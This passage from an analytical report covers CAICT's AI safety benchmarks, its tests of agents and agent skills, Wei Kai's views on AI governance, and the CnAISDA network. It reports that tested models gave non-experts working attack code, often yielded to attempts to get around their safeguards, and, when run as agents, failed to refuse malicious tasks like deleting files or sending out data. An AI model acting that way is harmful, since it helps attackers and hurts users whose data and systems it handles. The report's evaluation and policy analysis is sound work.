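Written requests produced the most worrying figures. People without expert knowledge obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of outputs could cause real harm without any changes. The models refused less than 40% of more advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. They resisted 53.7% of requests for malicious changes to existing code. CAICT also found errors in the explanation tasks, but considered them less open to misuse.

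Concordia AI does not report the number of attempts behind these percentages. It is also unclear whether the 9.5% refers to all outputs or only to those that contained working attack code. CAICT's January 2026 report describes a coding test set of more than 15,000 items in nine programming languages. These results may well come from that set, but the report does not link it to the percentages, so the number of successful attacks cannot be reliably calculated from the 32.7% figure.

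A comparison with people who had no AI model would also help. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an American industry body, recommended this at the event where Wei spoke. He wanted evaluators to measure how much a system adds to what someone could already do with tools such as web search. Neither summary of CAICT's results mentions such a comparison.

Working code is also only one part of a cyberattack. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab and two partner institutions tested seven frontier models in more realistic conditions. Some models could exploit a single weakness, but none got past real defences such as web application firewalls. CAICT's result is therefore stronger evidence of how readily the models help than of how much damage an amateur could have done with them, though it is still serious because anyone can download the models.

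### Agents, skills and the missing tests

On 10 February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which Concordia AI called the most comprehensive overhaul so far. The new framework covers agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, and safety in industries such as energy and finance. It also adds the frontier risks of self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. CAICT made loss of control a formal part of its testing plans within three months of giving it medium-low priority.

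The first results under the new version covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents rarely generated harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. A test that only checks a model's answers could miss this weakness, since an agent may write nothing offensive while deleting files or sending out private data.

Agents had become an urgent subject in China that winter because OpenClaw, an agent program, was spreading rapidly. Several government bodies issued security warnings about it, and AIIA responded by testing the security of cloud providers that host it. CAICT researchers also worked with two universities to disclose a vulnerability in OpenClaw and provide a patch.

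In April 2026 CAICT began its first tests of agent "skills", the packaged tools, data and services through which an agent acts on the outside world. The Chinese industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026) reports that the tests use 15 indicators and more than 70 detailed items. These fall into three groups, covering whether a skill does what it should, whether people can control when and how an agent uses it, and whether it complies with the rules. CAICT was responding to high costs and poor scheduling as well as security flaws, so a good score would partly reflect ordinary product quality.

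Wei may be able to carry some of this work into national standards, because in March 2026 he became a vice-chair of TC260's new working group on AI safety. That year's priorities included agent safety and guardrails. The group's chair, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, also wanted countries to explore recognizing one another's test results.

Chemical and biological misuse remains the clearest gap. Wei's institute warned in December 2024 that people could abuse AI's weapons-related capabilities and threaten all of humanity. Concordia AI found no discussion of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks in the November 2025 report and was surprised, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed them. Version 2.0 allows for such tests under misuse in dangerous fields, but the categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the framework. Concordia AI could not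 tell when the rest would follow.

*10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes a platform run by another organization in China, Concordia AI, that already tracks models from 15 developers for biological, chemical and cyberattack risks and for loss of control. CAICT has far closer ties to Chinese developers than Concordia AI does, so a lack of access is unlikely to explain why CAICT's published results still omit biology and chemistry.

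## Wei Kai's views on development, safety and international cooperation

Wei's fullest published statement of his own views is his article in the autumn 2024 issue of *Foreign Affairs Journal*, which the Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs publishes in English. Most of the article's ten pages describe what AI can do for China's economy and for developing countries, and the argument about safety takes up about one page. His later public remarks on safety are short. Much of what a reader might take for his position comes from CAICT as an institution, its president Yu Xiaohui or other colleagues.

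### Innovation first, with governance alongside

Wei starts with economic growth. He compares the AI Plus Initiative, the government's 2024 plan to spread AI through the economy, with the 2015 Internet Plus Initiative, which he credits with laying the foundation for a decade of digital growth. Much of his evidence comes from industry. He reports that when China converted 421 factories into national models of intelligent manufacturing, production efficiency rose by about 34.8% and carbon emissions fell by about 21.2%. He does not separate the effect of AI from that of the other new equipment.

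Wei writes that China must "speed up development and strengthen governance at the same time". He is less clear about what should happen when the two conflict. He says that China's governance measures give "top priority" to innovation and development, but also that preventing security risks is their "starting point and ultimate goal". One way to reconcile these statements is that rules exist to deal with risks, and regulators should choose the ones that hold back innovation least, though he doesn't spell this out.

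Wei's wording favours innovation more than China's 2023 regulation on generative AI, one of the rules he cites. The regulation gives development and safety equal emphasis, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CAICT's January 2026 report differs slightly from both, treating safety as a condition for sustainable growth, but this is the institution's view and not necessarily Wei's.

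Wei proposes turning widely accepted principles into standards that companies can apply. For example, a standard based on the principle that people should be able to control an AI system might require that a user can stop an AI agent halfway through a task. The developer would build in that function, a third party would test it and issue a certificate, and an industry body could publicize the product as good practice. Wei wants companies to apply such requirements from research through to everyday use.

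Certification would add an outside check to a system that otherwise relies on self-discipline, but only for companies that ask for it. Wei's institute does such testing, so it would benefit from the system he recommends.

### Who does what

Wei wants the government to provide guidance, companies to govern themselves, industry bodies to organize self-discipline, and the public to supervise. He also wants companies to strengthen their internal controls, and to disclose information and share resources through industry bodies. AIIA's AI Safety Commitments and the disclosures that followed closely fit this description, but that does not show that Wei designed them.

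The public's role is the least developed part of Wei's views. He calls for better public understanding of AI and its risks, and encourages the media to help with supervision. But people need information to supervise a company, and CAICT publishes most of its test results without naming the models. Wei also doesn't explain what should happen if a journalist or customer finds a problem. He says little about inspections and penalties, which the Cyberspace Administration handles in practice.

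At the World Internet Conference's Wuzhen summit in November 2026, CAICT joined Huawei, Tencent, Ant Group, Alibaba, Douyin and others in launching a self-discipline pact on the development of AI agents. The 20 founding organizations agreed on principles for trust between agents and for the infrastructure that connects them. It is not known whether Wei was involved in the pact.

### The risks he names and those he leaves out

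Wei lists the risks in a single sentence near the end of the article: changes in employment, threats to digital and physical security, and ethical problems. He does not discuss the use of AI to make mass-casualty weapons. He also does not discuss loss of control, although he writes that the era of "general AI" is dawning and that AI should be "controllable".

He would have known about both subjects, since he cites TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers them. But the article was written for foreign readers about sharing the benefits of AI, so it is weak evidence that he dismisses the most serious risks. A few months earlier, at Concordia AI's forum in Shanghai, he had stressed the need to test models against red lines.

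Loss of control has since become more prominent in official Chinese statements. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control", as quoted in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a Cyberspace Administration official, named extreme loss of control and misuse among five main AI risks, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026). Wei might well write a different list today, but he is not known to have published one.

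### Later remarks by Wei and his colleagues

Wei's most substantial later comment appeared on 20 July 2026 in *AI迈入智能体时代 安全能力建设提速*, an article about the safety of AI agents in the Chinese economic newspaper 经济参考报. He called evaluation a "compass" for technical progress, a link between innovation and industrial use, and a basis for safety governance. His 2024 article presented third-party tests mainly as a way to help companies meet requirements, but here he describes evaluation as also helping developers decide what to build.

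The newspaper adds that identity checks, limits on permissions, audits of behaviour, monitoring for anomalies and real-time responses will become important for agents. It is unclear whether this is Wei's view or the reporter's. Wei does not say in the quotation which dangers he would test for first.

Yu Xiaohui has been more explicit than Wei about catastrophe, notably in his July 2025 warning about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. Wei is not known to have commented on such misuse in his own name, although his institute raised the danger of AI-enabled weapons in its December 2024 report.

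The contrast between the two men may partly reflect the settings in which they spoke. Yu gave his warning at a Shanghai session on AI safety whose guests included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. At a forum on industrial upgrading in March 2026, he talked about the public's enthusiasm for a new open-source agent and urged companies to make their models and agents more secure, according to GMT8 Press' *Yu Xiaohui, Dean of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology* (2026).

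Another colleague, CAICT vice president Ao Li, told a Beijing finance forum on 20 October 2026 that AI risk was moving from "saying the wrong thing" to "doing the wrong thing" and had begun to cause economic losses. According to 凤凰网's *信通院副院长敖立：AI风险正从“说错话”向“做错事”转变* (2026), he also warned that a model's behaviour can change quickly from one version to the next, so a test on a single date is weak evidence of its long-term safety. Because many products now rely on similar underlying models, one defect could also cause harm in several industries at once.

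If Ao is right, a certificate of the kind Wei proposed in 2024 would soon go out of date unless testers repeated the evaluation and monitored the product in use. Ao's solution includes insurance for the remaining risk. CAICT and the insurer PICC have taken one company's AI agent from risk assessment to an application for liability cover, and have set up monitoring for after the policy starts.

### The United Nations and developing countries

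Wei bases his case for international cooperation on fairness. He argues that because AI will affect every country, every country has a right to use it and share in the gains. He wants the United Nations at the centre of this cooperation and developing countries to have more say in the rules. As evidence of China's commitment, he cites the China-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024, and the Chinese action plan that followed in September.

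Wei mostly uses "capacity building" to mean helping countries adopt AI. He describes a centre through which China and the other BRICS countries, a group of large emerging economies, would exchange information, run joint projects and align their standards. He also points to an ITU collection of AI projects as a sign that useful applications are spreading. The ITU received 219 submissions from 38 countries and selected 53, in fields such as medicine, farming and transport.

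One clear advantage of the UN over a small club of AI powers is that countries without advanced AI companies have a vote there. But Wei does not explain how the UN could find out that a company had built a dangerous model, or persuade rival powers to restrain their own developers.

Duncan Cass-Beggs, who heads an AI risk programme at a Canadian think tank, raised a related objection in Paris in February 2025. He agreed that the UN could help spread the benefits of AI, but argued that preventing extreme risks such as loss of control depends more on the few major countries with the most advanced technology. The Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025) records his remarks. At the 2024 Shanghai forum where Wei spoke, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued for "safety in parallel". He doubted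 that national leaders could agree quickly and wanted American and Chinese experts to start by comparing good practice.

These approaches are compatible. Cass-Beggs was speaking at the launch of CnAISDA, whose founding proposal keeps the UN as the central forum but also has safety institutes in different countries discuss common risks directly. The proposal also calls for leading AI countries to help others build safety-testing platforms. That would give developing countries some way to check the systems they import, which Wei's article does not discuss.

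### CnAISDA and Wei's place in it

CnAISDA is meant to represent China in discussions with foreign AI safety institutes. By November 2024, ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, had formed an international network of such institutes, but China was not among them. CnAISDA's website appeared shortly before the Paris AI Action Summit, where the association held its launch on 11 February 2025.

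Its eight founding members include three academic institutions (Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences), three research laboratories (the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Lab and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute) and two think tanks linked to the government (CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development). Each member continues its own work. Singer and colleagues argue that this arrangement spared the government from choosing one institution over its rivals. They also note that the Chinese name uses the word for "network" and puts "development" before "safety", reversing the English order.

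CAICT's speaker at the launch was Wei Liang, a vice president who is easy to confuse with Wei Kai. Wei Liang spoke about the AI Safety Commitments and the AI Safety Benchmark, subjects close to Wei Kai's work.

In October 2025, AI Frontiers counted Wei Kai among the leaders shown on CnAISDA's website, alongside Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. But DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports that when the site first appeared, it listed ten "experts" without giving their roles and named no director. No description of Wei's duties in the association is known.

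### What CnAISDA has done since Paris

In July 2025 CnAISDA hosted the Shanghai session at which Yu launched the Commitments Framework. Four Turing Award winners and more than 20 other Chinese and foreign experts attended. Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre under the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, gave an opening speech, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*, a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (2025). Wei does not appear in the report.

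A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on the evaluation of frontier AI, safety standards and international cooperation. More than 70 people took part, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain, India and Singapore, and foreign embassy officials. *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), from the Institute for AI International Governance, gives the programme. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, warned of misuse, loss of control over long tasks and the erosion of people's ability to think. Other speakers presented safety benchmarks and a method for grading how well an organization manages AI safety. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognize one another's standards.

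Wei was not among the named speakers, who came from Tsinghua and Shanghai AI Lab. There is no evidence that he was one of the 70 attendees, though he could have been. CAICT's absence from the speakers' list is surprising because the meeting was about evaluation and CAICT does testing work.

### A channel for experts or a diplomatic front

One reason for the favourable view of CnAISDA is that its leaders Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi had all warned publicly about catastrophic AI risks before it was founded. A MIRI memo counts their leadership among the signs that China is willing to cooperate, but the memo was written to collect encouraging statements, and it misdates CnAISDA's founding to June 2025. Singer and colleagues argue more persuasively that foreign institutes now know whom to contact and that Chinese experts who worry about severe risks have gained standing at home.

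The same three researchers also wrote the more sceptical article in AI Frontiers. They found in 2025 that CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own, had no Chinese-language website and did not test models itself. By comparison, Britain's institute began with £50 million a year and employed more than 100 people. They suspected that Beijing supported CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

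Some of that criticism still seems to hold. In July 2026 the organizers still described CnAISDA as a collaborative network and a platform for dialogue. They promised more research on evaluation and work on standards, but announced no testing programme, power to inspect companies or agreement with a foreign institute. Its resources may have grown, since no public figures for its staff or budget are known. The doubt about government support has weakened, because an official of the state planning agency has publicly confirmed its backing.

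The 2026 dialogue also drew foreign participants, including some from the United States, where Singer and colleagues had expected little interest in contact. But CnAISDA is only one of several channels for international contact on AI. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which co-hosted the dialogue, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, since 2019. In May 2026 the Chinese and American presidents agreed to open a government dialogue on AI, where the two governments could make commitments that CnAISDA, as a network of research institutions, cannot.
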